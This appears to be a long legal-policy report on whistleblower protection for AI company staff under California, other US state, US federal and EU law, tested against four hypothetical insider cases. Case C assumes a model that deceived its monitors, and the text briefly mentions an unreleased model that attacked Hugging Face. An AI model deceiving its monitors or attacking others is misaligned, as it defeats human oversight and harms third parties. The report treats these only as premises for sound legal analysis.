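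How much the first duty helps depends on what the company chose to promise. Bullock and Arnold warned in 2025 that a law protecting staff only when their employer broke its own policies would discourage companies from adopting strong ones. SB 53 reduces this problem by requiring every large developer to have a framework and listing the subjects it must cover, but it does not prescribe what the developer must promise. Staff have something definite to report if their company skips a test it promised to run before every release, but very little if it promised only to "take appropriate measures."

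SB 53 imposes fewer duties on smaller frontier developers, and its civil penalties apply only to large ones. An employee of a smaller developer can still report a false statement about catastrophic risk under section 1102.5, because the statement is unlawful even though SB 53 does not let the state fine the company for it.

LawAI's January 2026 count of large frontier developers left out xAI. That omission was doubtful even then, because xAI had merged in 2025 with the social network X, whose revenue was well above $500 million. Google, Meta and Anthropic also easily pass the revenue test, so their status depends only on computing power. Anthropic described itself as one of the developers the law would govern in its letter supporting the bill. By December 2026, OpenAI, xAI, Google and Anthropic were probably all large frontier developers, and Meta may have been too.

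SB 53 does not require California to publish a list of frontier developers, but an employee can look for indirect evidence that her company is one, such as a framework it has published to comply with the act. Frontier developers must also notify covered employees of their rights, either through workplace notices or in writing each year. Either kind of notice shows that the company considers itself a frontier developer, and a notice sent to her personally suggests that it considers her a covered employee.

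### The four test cases in California

The safety employee in case A is clearly a covered employee, and chemical weapons are on the list, but the text of section 1107.1 appears not to protect her because she estimates only 40 deaths. LawAI criticises the law because it seems to treat even a risk of 49 deaths as too small to report.

She may still be protected, because the statute depends on whether there is a material *risk* of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, and her estimate of 40 deaths may be an average. If she thinks that an attack has a 50% chance of killing 20 people, a 30% chance of killing 40 and a 20% chance of killing 90, the average is 40. SB 53 does not define "material", and a court could well find that a 20% chance of 90 deaths qualifies. She should therefore record the range of outcomes that her evidence supports. Serious injuries also count, so an attack that killed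 40 people and seriously injured 11 others would exceed the threshold, with a total of 51.

She should also read the company's framework before concluding that the release is lawful. If it commits the company to particular safeguards for any model that gives expert-level help with chemical weapons, releasing the model without them breaks SB 53, and her report would qualify for protection regardless of the number of victims. If the framework makes no such commitment, Tech Policy Press points to California's common-law claim for wrongful discharge, which lets workers sue if their dismissal violates public policy. The courts generally require that policy to rest on a constitution, statute or regulation. The company would argue that her report did not meet the Legislature's threshold of more than 50 people.

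In case B, the subject of the report easily qualifies, because a company that already had the tester's contrary results could hardly claim good faith. However, the tester is a contractor, and both sections protect only employees. He can still send the information to the state, but neither section would stop the company from ending his contract.

A court may not accept the company's description of the tester as a contractor, however. LawAI suggests that a contractor who works full-time for one company on a long-term contract could argue that he is really an employee. California's general test favours such arguments because it presumes that a worker is an employee unless the company proves that he is free from its control, does work outside its usual business and has an independent trade of his own. Model testing looks like part of an AI company's usual business, though the law exempts many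 professional services and contracts between businesses. Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* advises developers to consider making sure that their contractors follow compliant practices, because the state defines "employee" so broadly. The tester could therefore argue in court that he is an employee, but he could not rely on that argument when deciding whether to speak.

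The engineer in case C does not need to be a covered employee, because the company would break the law by failing to report the incident on time. Section 1102.5 protects his report to the Office of Emergency Services, a government agency. LawAI confirms that staff can report a missed incident if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company did not file. The engineer therefore needs grounds for believing both that the model deceived its monitors and that the company did not report it. His colleagues' accounts may be enough for the first. For the second, a statement from a colleague who handles incident reports that nobody had filed one would be much better evidence than the absence of any announcement, since the filings are confidential. LawAI notes that this rule gives companies a reason to tell staff when they have filed, so that nobody reports them unnecessarily.

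In case D, the researcher has a qualifying job and strong evidence of a grave danger. The company may also have broken the law by withholding the results, if SB 53 required it to publish or submit them. She still isn't protected if she takes the results to an outside evaluator or a journalist, because neither section lists them as recipients. LawAI finds no explicit protection for public disclosure even when the danger is imminent. Even an evaluator who works inside the company is not her manager or a covered employee. If she reported to the attorney general first, the company could not lawfully punish her for that report, but it could still act against her for a later leak.

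### How the bill narrowed

For much of 2025, the bill covered contractors like the tester in case B. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis of the March text, describes protection for employees regardless of role. The committee justified this protection by citing the information gap between companies and regulators. The threshold was then more than 100 deaths or serious injuries.

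By July, the bill had expanded to count contractors, freelancers, unpaid advisers and board members as employees if they worked on catastrophic risk, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). It would also have banned contracts that stopped outside testing organisations from warning the authorities. The committee's amendments lowered the threshold from 100 people to 50, so the final figure is stricter on companies than the original.

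Then, between 2 and 5 September, amendments limited the new protection to covered employees, removing contractors and outside organisations. They also removed mandatory independent audits, which would have begun in 2030. The state therefore gave up a future source of outside evidence while reducing protection for people who could have provided some of that evidence. The Assembly sent the bill back to the committee because the changes were substantial, according to the transcript of the 11 September hearing in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025).

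The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote in its analysis for that hearing that the changes were meant "to address opposition concerns". Sunny Gandhi of Encode, an advocacy group that co-sponsored the bill, told the Public Press that AI companies had worried about bad publicity and the exposure of their trade secrets. He thought that the more people the law protected, the more of them might use it unfairly. The companies' worry about trade secrets was reasonable, but it does not explain this change very well. The July bill protected reports only to the attorney general, federal authorities and people inside the company, and it already exempted staff reports from the public records law, so contractors could not have used it to embarrass a company in the press.

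A better argument for a limit, from LawAI, is that people responsible for safety incidents are probably best placed to judge the risks, so their reports should be better informed. That might justify excluding a salesperson from reporting catastrophic risks, but it does not justify excluding a contractor who ran the tests.

The California Chamber of Commerce, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet objected to having special rules for AI at all, in a letter reproduced in an Assembly floor analysis, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). They argued that existing law drew a clear line by tying protection to illegal conduct, whereas researchers could easily disagree about what counts as a "substantial danger". This is a fair criticism of the wording, and critics who wanted broader protection made a similar point about the threshold. The groups' claim that existing laws already covered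 such reports was weaker. They cited the federal Sarbanes-Oxley Act as protecting people who report dangers to public health, but its whistleblower provision for company staff covers fraud and breaches of securities rules. The groups were still asking for amendments after the September changes narrowed the bill.

Supporters of the earlier versions were disappointed. Margaux Ewen of the Signals Network, which helps whistleblowers, found the narrower definition "concerning" because the industry already had so little regulation. Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy told the Public Press that under the final text an employee would need "a crystal ball" to show how much damage a risk would cause. Reasonable cause is enough, so this overstates the burden, but an employee deciding whether to risk her job might well see it as Rosenberg does.

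Nobody outside the process can tell who asked for contractors to be removed. Wiener told the Public Press that he could not recall the details, and his office declined to name the people involved. His staff confirmed that he had talks with TechNet and that Anthropic had provided "technical assistance". The newspaper requested the legislative records but received only letters to other committees, because the Senate Rules Committee withheld communications with Wiener under a legal exemption.

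### New York, Illinois and Colorado

Section 740 of New York's Labor Law already protected reports of dangerous practices that might be lawful before California passed SB 53, which Wiener described as the first such law he knew of. Section 740 covers every industry and protects people who report what they reasonably believe is a breach of law or "a substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety". It has no minimum number of deaths, and LawAI reads it as covering significant harm to even a single person. It also protects former employees and individual independent contractors.

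New York's law, unlike California's, normally requires workers to make a good-faith effort to tell a supervisor and give the employer a reasonable chance to correct the problem before they go to a public body. Exceptions include cases of imminent and serious danger and cases in which the worker reasonably believes that the supervisor already knows and will not act.

Two of the four insiders would be much better off if they worked in New York. The employee in case A could report a danger that threatened 40 people, and she would probably not need to notify her managers again, since they had already decided to go ahead. The tester in case B would count as an employee if he worked as an individual, and he had already given the company his results. The engineer in case C would probably have to raise the matter internally first, unless an exception applied, so he could be left unprotected earlier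 than in California. The researcher in case D would still be unprotected, because neither a private evaluator nor a journalist is a supervisor or a public body.

New York's RAISE Act, the state's law on frontier developers, has no whistleblower provisions of its own. The Californian committee's July analysis described an earlier version that protected employees and contractors, with fines of $10,000 per violation. By the time Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025, the state had chosen to rely on its existing law, according to the Public Press. Most insiders lose nothing by this and may benefit, because a special section modelled on California's could have suggested that only safety staff were protected. The RAISE Act will still help them from January 2027, because they will be able to report breaches of its duties as breaches of law under section 740.

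An employee in Illinois should start with the older Illinois Whistleblower Act, whether or not the state's new frontier law, SB 315, contains whistleblower terms. The older act sets no minimum number of victims, so the employee in case A would qualify with her estimate of 40 deaths. Because the act requires only good faith, someone with incomplete evidence is also safer in Illinois than in California.

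Colorado's proposal, HB25-1212, did include AI-specific whistleblower terms. Bullock and Arnold quote wording that would have protected staff with reasonable cause to believe that a developer's activities "pose a substantial risk to public safety or security", even if the developer was complying with every law. That would have covered case A without requiring a minimum number of victims. But HB25-1212 is only a bill, so it gives nobody legal protection.

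Frontier laws are also more open to legal challenge than general employment laws. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the US attorney general to sue to overturn state AI regulations. SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it, or where it strictly conflicts with a federal agency's contract with a frontier developer. Section 1102.5, New York's section 740 and the Illinois Whistleblower Act are not specific to AI, so a challenge to state AI laws would probably leave them in force. But if SB 53's transparency duties were overturned, section 1102.5 would no longer protect California staff who report breaches of them.

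## Checking whether a disclosure is protected under US federal law, and what Congress is considering

Federal law applies nationwide, but Congress has never passed a general whistleblower statute for private employees. The Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989 covers only government staff, as Sayidali and colleagues point out. Company employees have to rely on statutes for particular industries or kinds of wrongdoing. Someone who reports a dangerous AI model therefore has federal protection only if the report also involves something one of those statutes covers, such as investor fraud or a government contract.

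### Securities law

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 protects employees of listed companies who report what they reasonably believe is fraud or a breach of Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) rules to a federal agency, a member of Congress or a supervisor. Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows* notes that this can include staff of listed companies with AI products. Google and Meta employees have had this protection for years, and Anthropic employees gained it when the company went public in November 2026. Staff of privately owned companies generally do not have it.

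Suppose a listed developer tells investors that it tests every model for biological risk before release, but an employee knows that it skipped the tests on its most profitable one. She can report this as possible fraud. She could also report that the company had hidden a serious theft of model weights, because SEC rules require listed companies to disclose material cybersecurity incidents. But if the company had never promised investors any testing, a report about the skipped tests would probably not qualify, however dangerous the model was. The act also covers reports of mail and wire fraud, so an employee might argue that lying to customers about safety is enough, but judges have not always agreed that such fraud counts without a link to shareholders.

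The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 can also help staff of private companies, since a private company that sells shares can defraud the people who buy them. However, in *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018), the Supreme Court held that the act protects only people who have reported to the SEC, so it does not protect an employee who tells only her manager or a state attorney general. The SEC has already brought cases over false claims about AI. Legal 500 describes its settlements with two investment advisers accused of "AI washing", or exaggerating their use of AI. A company that exaggerated the safety of its models could mislead investors in much the same way.

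### The SEC's rule against silencing people

Rule 21F-17, which the SEC adopted in 2011, forbids anyone to impede a person from contacting the agency directly about a possible securities violation. Enforcing a confidentiality agreement for that purpose, or threatening to, breaks the rule. The SEC does not have to prove that a contract kept anyone quiet, as Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues point out in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2026), an analysis of the federal bill for AIWI and the Center for AI Risk Management and Alignment, a research group.

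The July 2024 complaint about OpenAI's agreements relied on this rule, which protects employees' ability to contact the SEC directly. OpenAI's staff could not do that if, as alleged, they needed the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities. The complaint also alleged that the agreements made staff waive whistleblower payments. In 2023 the SEC fined Monolith Resources, an energy and technology company, $225,000 over a similar waiver in its exit agreements. Monolith was privately owned, so OpenAI could not have used its own private ownership as a defense.

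Senator Chuck Grassley wrote to Sam Altman in 2024 about OpenAI's "alleged use of illegally restrictive NDAs", according to Grassley's office. In 2025 he introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act.

Even strict enforcement of Rule 21F-17 would do little to protect most disclosures about safety, because the rule covers only communication with the SEC about securities law. A company could add an SEC exception to its contracts and still forbid a researcher to tell the Center for AI Standards and Innovation that a model helps people make weapons.

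### Government contracts

The False Claims Act lets private individuals sue on the government's behalf when a company has cheated it, and keep part of any money recovered. It also forbids retaliation against employees, contractors and agents who try to stop the fraud. The Act can apply to AI safety when a developer sells a model to a federal agency and lies about something that mattered to the sale, such as whether the model passed a required test. It would not cover someone whose only complaint is that the government should not buy the model. Alex Turner, for instance, objected to the terms of Google's deal with the Pentagon but did not allege fraud.

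Two less familiar statutes may do more for safety staff. Section 4712 of title 41 of the US Code covers employees of federal contractors and subcontractors, and section 4701 of title 10 covers those of defence contractors. Both protect reports of a "substantial and specific danger to public health or safety", and neither expressly requires the danger to come from the government's contract. Gitau and colleagues cite section 4712 only as a precedent for protecting outside evaluators. But these sections may already protect some AI staff, because the Pentagon gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each in July 2025.

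A careful lawyer would not rely on this argument alone. A company could reply that Congress meant to protect the government's spending, not to regulate everything a contractor does. Both statutes cover only reports to certain recipients, including members of Congress, inspectors general and law enforcement officials, and both make exceptions for intelligence work. An employee who moves from a company with federal contracts to one without them loses these statutes' protection for anything she reports about her new employer.

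The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 addresses a narrower risk, trade secret claims. It gives immunity from these claims to anyone who reveals a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report a suspected violation of law. The immunity does not cover reports of dangers that break no law, and it does not prevent the employer from firing the person who made the disclosure.

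### What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act would protect

Six senators, three from each party and Grassley among them, introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* on 15 May 2025. The bill would protect insiders who report an "AI security vulnerability" or an "AI violation", even if they are mistaken, as long as they reasonably believe that the conduct they report is one of the two.

An AI security vulnerability is any lapse in security that could let someone acquire "emerging" AI technology by theft or other means. Emerging technology is a system that performs at or above the state of the art at the time of the lapse. A lapse can qualify even if nothing was stolen and the company broke no law. William Saunders's claim that hundreds of OpenAI engineers could have stolen the company's most advanced models would fit the definition closely. A similar flaw in the security of a model several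 years out of date might not.

Under the bill, an AI violation can be any breach of federal law that is related to AI or committed while developing, deploying or using it. A company can also commit one by failing to respond appropriately when AI may pose a "substantial and specific danger" to national security or to public health or safety. LawAI considers the protection for reports of danger the bill's most important feature because it fills a gap in section 1102.5 of the California Labor Code.

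The phrase "substantial and specific danger" comes from the law for government employees, and courts have interpreted it for decades. In a case brought by Teresa Chambers, a former chief of the US Park Police who had told a newspaper that her force was short of officers, a federal appeals court considered how likely the harm was, how soon it might happen and how serious it would be. Sayidali and colleagues add that courts have not required a catastrophe, which makes the federal test much easier to meet than SB 53's threshold. But a report must be specific, so Jacob Coxon's warning that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade would probably fail the test unless he tied it to a particular system or decision.

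The bill would cover current and former employees and independent contractors. It sets no minimum for computing power or revenue, so it would apply to a hospital or bank that uses AI as well as to a frontier developer. It excludes common commercial products with AI embedded in them, such as word processors and map software. A company might try to use that exclusion for a powerful assistant built into its office programs.

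Under the bill, an insider could report to the US attorney general, a regulatory or law enforcement agency, any member or committee of Congress, a supervisor, or a colleague with the power to deal with the problem. She could not sign away these rights in a contract or arbitration agreement. In a statement from his office (2025), Senator Chris Coons, the lead Democratic sponsor, described the bill as a response to "how much more tech companies know" about the harms of their products than regulators do.

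### The four test cases under federal law

| Case | Existing federal law | The bill as introduced |
|---|---|---|
| A: a lawful release that could cost about 40 lives | Possible protection, if the company is a federal contractor | Probably protected |
| B: a contract tester who reports a false safety report | Possible protection, if the falsehood misled investors or a federal buyer | Probably protected |
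| C: an engineer who reports a missed incident deadline | Little or none | Uncertain |
| D: a researcher who goes to an evaluator or a journalist | None | None |

The safety employee in case A knows of no fraud, so securities law does not help her. If her company has federal contracts, she could argue that section 4712 or 4701 protects her report of a danger. The bill would put her in a much better position, because it requires no minimum number of deaths and her managers have seen the results and decided to go ahead. The company might add a filter to the model and claim that this was an appropriate response. She would then need reasonable grounds for thinking that the filter was inadequate, such as a test showing how easily people could get around it.

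A smaller doubt is whether the bill would protect her disclosure to a state attorney general. Gitau and colleagues want Congress to add state regulators and state attorneys general to the bill's list, which suggests they think it covers only federal officials. However, the bill refers to "a regulatory or law enforcement agency" without the word "federal", and a state attorney general's office enforces the law. Until a court settled this, she would be safer telling Congress or the US attorney general as well.

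The tester in case B might already have a claim under the False Claims Act, which covers contractors, if the company used the false report to sell the model to a federal agency. If it used the report to raise money, he could go to the SEC, but Dodd-Frank's ban on retaliation refers to the terms of "employment", so a court might decide that it does not cover him. The bill would cover him as a contractor, but the company's false statement breaks SB 53, a state law, and the bill does not count a breach of state law as an AI violation. He would do better to report the danger that the statement concealed, since hiding evidence that a model helps with biological weapons is hard to describe as an appropriate response to that danger. He could also argue that the statement deceived consumers in breach of federal trade law.

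The engineer in case C gains least from the bill. The deadline his company missed was set by California law, so the company has not broken federal law, and the bill's protection for reports of danger depends on how the company dealt with the model. If it quickly repaired the monitoring system but never filed the report, it may have responded appropriately to the danger and still broken state law. Section 1102.5 already protects him in California, but an engineer in a state without a similar law might have no protection, even under the bill.

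The bill would protect the researcher in case D if she reported to any member of Congress, but its list of recipients does not include outside evaluators or journalists. Existing statutes would not protect the leak either, though she might be able to claim protection under them for an earlier report to an agency.

### The gaps that AIWI lists

AIWI wants Congress to pass the bill, preferably with amendments. Gitau and colleagues object most strongly to the words "failure to appropriately respond", which they call unprecedented in federal whistleblower law. They argue that an insider would have to show that a danger existed and that the company handled it badly, and that the company could defend itself by pointing to any response, however superficial. They want the bill to protect a report of the danger itself.

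The problem is real, but the reasonable-belief standard makes it less severe than they suggest, because an insider would not have to prove that the response was inadequate. The wording may do more harm earlier. If an employee finds a danger on Monday and tells her manager that afternoon, the company has had no chance to respond. On a strict reading, her first warning is not yet a report of a violation, so the bill might not protect the early internal warnings that companies say they want.

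The bill also leaves a gap for outside evaluators. METR's researchers see unreleased models, but they are employed by METR, not the developer. Gitau and colleagues conclude that the bill would not protect these researchers from retaliation by the developer whose conduct they want to report. METR could not punish a researcher for telling the government what he had seen, since the bill does not require the danger to be the employer's own. But the developer could end METR's access or ask for a different researcher. The proposed amendment would cover anyone with access to a non-public system under a written agreement, and would bar retaliation by any organisation that can influence that person's work.

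The remaining proposals fall into several groups:

- **State law.** Reports of breaches of AI-related state law would qualify, which would settle the engineer's position in case C.
- **Helping and refusing.** The law would protect someone who helps a colleague make a report, or who refuses an order that she reasonably believes is illegal.
- **Contracts.** The bill would void a waiver of its rights, but it would not punish a company for keeping a threatening clause in its contracts. A ban modelled on Rule 21F-17 would do so, and could help employees who never find out that the clause is void.
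- **Visas.** Withdrawing sponsorship because of a report would count as retaliation, and the employee could get permission to work and remain for up to two years, renewable while the case continued.
- **Money and penalties.** The remedies would expressly include shares, and companies would face fines of up to 1% of worldwide revenue for each violation. Individuals could face fines and, in deliberate cases, criminal charges.
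- **Going public.** The law would protect public disclosure if official channels had failed or would be futile, or if the danger was imminent and serious. Classified information would remain outside the protection.

Gitau and colleagues acknowledge that letting employees go directly to the public would be unprecedented in the United States. That is true for employees of private companies, but the Whistleblower Protection Act can protect federal employees who go to the press. In 2015 the Supreme Court ruled for Robert MacLean, an air marshal who had told a reporter that the government planned to cut the number of marshals on some flights. Congress could draw on this American model, but it would still have to decide how much technical detail an AI employee could publish, since instructions for bypassing a safeguard would usually help attackers more than a staffing plan would.

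### Objections to the bill

Few critics have attacked the federal bill by name, so the best guides to the likely objections are the campaign against SB 53 and the federal bill's text. Business groups will probably repeat their objection that researchers could easily disagree about what counts as a substantial danger. That objection is stronger for a company whose safety team finds dangerous capabilities in every new model, because almost any of those findings could become the basis of a whistleblower complaint.

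This objection is the best argument for keeping the words that AIWI wants to remove. If the law protected only reports of dangers that the company had mishandled, a researcher could not turn every worrying test result into a case against her employer. A compromise would protect any good-faith internal warning, but protect reports made outside the company only if its response had been inadequate. That would resolve the difficulty with Monday's warning without protecting every report of a test result to the federal government.

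The bill also defines an AI violation very broadly, to include any breach of federal law committed while using AI. An accountant who reported tax fraud might therefore qualify for protection if the company had used AI software to prepare the figures. As companies use AI for more of their work, the bill could become a general whistleblower law that Congress never debated as one. Supporters might welcome that, but an opponent could reasonably ask them to limit the bill to serious breaches or to companies that develop advanced models. The second limit would exclude an employee who learned that a hospital's AI system was harming patients.

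The bill also raises a security concern. It would protect an engineer who told any member of Congress about an unrepaired flaw in a developer's defences, and few members' offices can keep such information from foreign intelligence services. Limiting the list of recipients to agencies and committees with secure systems would reduce that risk, but it would also exclude insiders' own representatives, whom many might find easiest to approach.

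AI companies lobbying against other whistleblower laws have also objected on trade-secret grounds. That objection is weaker against this bill, which protects only "lawful" acts and does not protect disclosures to the press. A company could still discipline someone who needlessly copied its source code, but it would have to show that it was punishing the copying and not the report.

### The rival texts

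In June 2026 Grassley and Coons offered nearly identical protections as an amendment to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence policy bill. The original bill already covered contractors, although Sayidali and colleagues credit the amendment with adding them. The amendment's advantage is that Congress almost always passes the defence bill.

The Great American AI Act began as a 269-page discussion draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released on 4 June. Obernolte also co-sponsored the House version of Grassley's bill. Sayidali and colleagues report that the draft included its own whistleblower protections, which they regard as an advance only "to an extent". The draft would also have imposed a three-year suspension of state laws on how companies build AI models. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*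 (2026) reports that 203 state legislators signed a letter opposing the suspension.

*11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) explains that the sponsors then divided the draft. The safety provisions became the FRONTIER Act, introduced on 23 July, which would require developers to publish risk plans, report incidents and submit to outside verification. It is unclear which of the resulting bills, if any, now contains the whistleblower provisions.

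The FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing their own duties on transparency, audits and incident reporting. Staff in California could still rely on section 1102.5, which covers breaches of federal as well as state law, provided that the new federal duties were as strong as the ones they replaced. In states with weaker employment laws, staff who reported a breach of the federal duties would have no federal protection. If Congress also passed Grassley's bill, however, the engineer in case C could report the missed deadline as a breach of federal law.

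Anthropic's draft federal bill was leaked, but Anthropic's chief executive publicly proposed four measures to Congress on 30 November. None of them would protect an employee who reported a danger. Like the duties in the FRONTIER Act, they would help insiders indirectly by making more kinds of dangerous conduct illegal. For example, he asked Congress to make risk assessments mandatory. Skipping one would then break federal law, and Grassley's bill would protect staff who reported it.

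### Where the bills stand

The Senate sent Senator Grassley's bill to its Committee on Health, Education, Labor and Pensions on the day he introduced it. *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, from Grassley's office, reported that 22 groups had written to the committee's chairman, Bill Cassidy, in support of the bill. More than a year after the bill was introduced, Legisletter's bill-tracking page, *S. 1792*, still listed the referral to committee as the latest action.

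In late September 2026 Grassley tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent, according to Legal 500. This procedure lets the Senate pass a bill without a recorded vote unless a senator objects. The attempt evidently failed, because the bill was still pending on 5 November. Legal 500 names no objector and gives no reason. The timing was poor. KUNC's *Senate leaves a lot undone as it wraps up its work* (2026) describes senators of both parties blocking one another's requests in the last week before the election campaign, including one for the Kids Online Safety Act. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reports that wider talks between the parties on AI safety had also stalled by 29 September.

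Whistleblower bills can pass the Senate without objection, as S. 4631 did on 21 May, according to the Congressional Record (2026). That bill amends section 4701 to protect defence contractors' staff from retaliation ordered by a federal employee. Grassley's bill, by contrast, would create rights against almost every employer that uses AI, so more senators have a constituent who might object.

The defence bill was the remaining route in 2026. As of 17 November, Congress still had to negotiate a final version and faced disputes over spending and Iran, according to The Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026). Negotiators can drop even provisions that both chambers have accepted. The chairman of the House Armed Services Committee doubted that "right to repair" rules would survive, although both bills contained versions of them, according to Defense Daily's *HASC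 Chair Rogers Casts Doubt On ‘Right To Repair’ Reform*. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that by 1 December the leaders of both parties in the House also wanted to add limits on chip exports. The whistleblower amendment therefore had to compete for space in a crowded bill.

Any bill that Congress has not passed by 3 January 2027 expires, and its sponsors must reintroduce it. Democrats will then control both chambers, by 56 seats to 44 in the Senate. Grassley will no longer chair the Judiciary Committee, but half of the bill's original Senate sponsors are Democrats, so a new version should find support. Lau and colleagues report that Trahan is already reworking the FRONTIER Act so that it would override only state laws that are less strict, and may proceed without Obernolte. Until Congress acts, an employee who wants to report a danger that breaks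 no law must rely on her state's law or, if her company sells to the government, on the largely untested argument about federal contractors.

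## Checking whether a disclosure is protected in the European Union and the United Kingdom

Employees in the European Union and the United Kingdom are covered by general whistleblower laws that apply to almost every industry, which the United States lacks at federal level. EU law protects people who report breaches of listed EU rules, and since August 2026 those rules have included the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. UK law also protects people who report dangers that break no rule, but an AI researcher there has no obvious official to report them to.

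### Whom the Directive protects

*Directive (EU) 2019/1937* (2019), known as the Whistleblower Directive, sets the EU's minimum standards. A directive binds governments rather than companies, so each member state had to write its own law by December 2021. The protection covers anyone who learned of a breach through work, including employees, self-employed contractors, shareholders, board members, volunteers, trainees and suppliers' staff. It also covers former staff, and job applicants for what they learned during recruitment. National law must also protect people who help with a report, colleagues and relatives who might face retaliation, and organisations connected to the whistleblower through work.

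Under the American bill, a developer could respond to a report from a researcher at METR, an outside evaluator, by ending METR's access to its models. In the EU, a researcher can report breaches at any organisation they deal with through work, and the Directive lists cancelling a contract for services as an example of retaliation. METR would have a harder case if its access were informal, with no contract, but the list of examples is not exhaustive.

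To be protected, a whistleblower needs reasonable grounds to believe, when she reports, that her information is true and that it concerns a breach the Directive covers. She doesn't lose protection if she is wrong about either. Her information can be a reasonable suspicion, and it can concern a breach that is very likely to happen or an attempt to hide one. But member states must provide penalties for people who knowingly report something false.

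She can report inside the company or go straight to a public authority. This is an advantage over New York, where workers normally have to try a supervisor first. Going public is much harder. The Directive protects a public disclosure in only two situations:

- She has already reported to an authority, with or without an internal report first, and nobody took appropriate action in time. The limit is normally three months, or six in justified cases.
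- She has reasonable grounds to believe that the breach may be an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest, that an authority would expose her to retaliation, or that it is unlikely to deal with the breach effectively, for example because it is colluding with the company.

An employee cannot sign these rights away, so an exit agreement like OpenAI's in 2024 could not lawfully prevent a qualifying report. She is also not liable for revealing a trade secret if she reasonably believed this was necessary to expose the breach. That condition would protect a researcher who hands over test results, but not one who also hands over source code the report doesn't need. The Directive leaves national rules on classified information in force, so it offers little protection to someone who objects to secret military work.

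### Article 87 and the omnibus law

Article 87 of the AI Act is a single sentence, which provides that the Directive "shall apply to the reporting of infringements of this Regulation" and to the protection of people who report them (Mishcon de Reya's *Article 87*, a law firm's copy of the text). It creates no separate regime for AI, so a person who reports a breach of the AI Act has the same rights as one who reports a breach of the rules on food safety or money laundering.

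Protection for reports of AI Act infringements began on 2 August 2026. Article 87 has no special starting date, so it took effect on the AI Act's general date of application. In eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, the European Commission gives the same date and says the Directive did not automatically cover these reports before then.

The omnibus law, which amended the AI Act and took effect on 27 July 2026, did not postpone this. The European Union's explanation of the new timetable keeps 2 August 2026 as the general date. The law delayed the duties for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, and gave generative AI systems already on the market four more months to start marking their output as AI-made. An independent guide, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, lists eleven changes to the AI Act, none of which concerns Article 87.

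The omnibus law changed what staff can report. It delayed the high-risk duties until December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system. Until then, an employee who finds that recruitment software lacks the controls those duties require cannot easily claim to be reporting a breach of the AI Act. The law also expanded what staff can report by adding two bans that apply from 2 December 2026. They cover AI systems that make sexual images of identifiable people without their consent and those that make child sexual abuse material.

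The exact date still matters to anyone who reported a breach of the AI Act before August and then faced retaliation. Some of them can rely on rules the Directive already covered, including those on product safety, consumer protection, personal data and network security. For example, an engineer who reported that a company had trained a model on medical records without a legal basis was reporting a breach of data protection law.

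AIWI's *EU AI Office Whistleblowing Channel Announced* (2025) argues more broadly that the AI Act is a product safety law and product safety was already on the Directive's list, so protection should have existed all along. This is doubtful, because the Directive covers only the laws named in its annex. The EU amended the Directive to add its laws on digital markets and crypto-assets, but by the end of 2024 it had not done the same for the AI Act.

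The missing entry could still cause trouble if a country copied the annex into its own law and never updated it. An employer there might argue that reports about AI fall outside the national law. The employee would reply that the AI Act is a regulation, which applies in every member state without national legislation. The employer could answer that Article 87 only refers to a directive, and that directives do not normally bind private companies. The employee has the stronger argument, because Article 87 would otherwise achieve very little, but few courts can have considered the question yet.

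### What counts as a breach for a general-purpose model

The AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose model to publish a summary of its training data. Most must also keep technical documentation, including test results. Providers of open-source models are exempt from this second duty unless the model has "systemic risk", which the law presumes above 10^25 computing operations. Article 55 also requires providers of models with systemic risk to evaluate the models, assess and mitigate their systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models and their infrastructure from attack. Failure to do any of these is a reportable breach. There is an exception for models put on the market before August 2025, whose providers have until August 2027 to comply. Koivula and Koch, in a guide for the Future of Life Institute's AI Act website, give the example of an employee who reports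 that such a model has inadequate cybersecurity.

The Directive does not protect someone who discloses a danger that breaks no rule, but the AI Act leaves a much smaller gap than Californian law does. Article 55 requires companies to mitigate systemic risks, so releasing a model with a serious known danger and no adequate safeguards is likely to be a breach. The definition of systemic risk sets no minimum number of deaths, but it requires significant effects that can spread at scale, so a company could argue that a danger to a few people does not meet it.

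The Directive also treats conduct that defeats the purpose of a rule as a breach. Suppose managers tell staff to discuss alarming test results only by telephone, so that the company's documentation for the AI Office looks complete. The AI Act might not explicitly forbid this, but an employee could report it as an attempt to defeat the purpose of the documentation rules.

Protection is less certain for a disclosure that a company broke a promise under the Code of Practice. The code helps companies show that they comply with the AI Act, but the omnibus law describes its legal effect as limited. Failing to provide a safeguard promised under the code is therefore evidence of a breach, but not automatically a breach. SB 53 is stricter because it makes a large developer's own framework binding.

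The largest uncertainty concerns models that stay inside the company. In the text published by the Emerging Technology Observatory, Article 2(8) of the AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a model or system goes on the market. Koivula and Koch consider it unclear whether the Directive covers risks that arise only from internal use. OpenAI had not released the model that attacked Hugging Face. An employee in Europe who had warned about a similar unreleased model before July 2026 could have faced the objection that the Directive did not cover her warning. Her case for protection would have been stronger if the company also sold the model, since Article 55 covers risks from a marketed model's development as well as its use.

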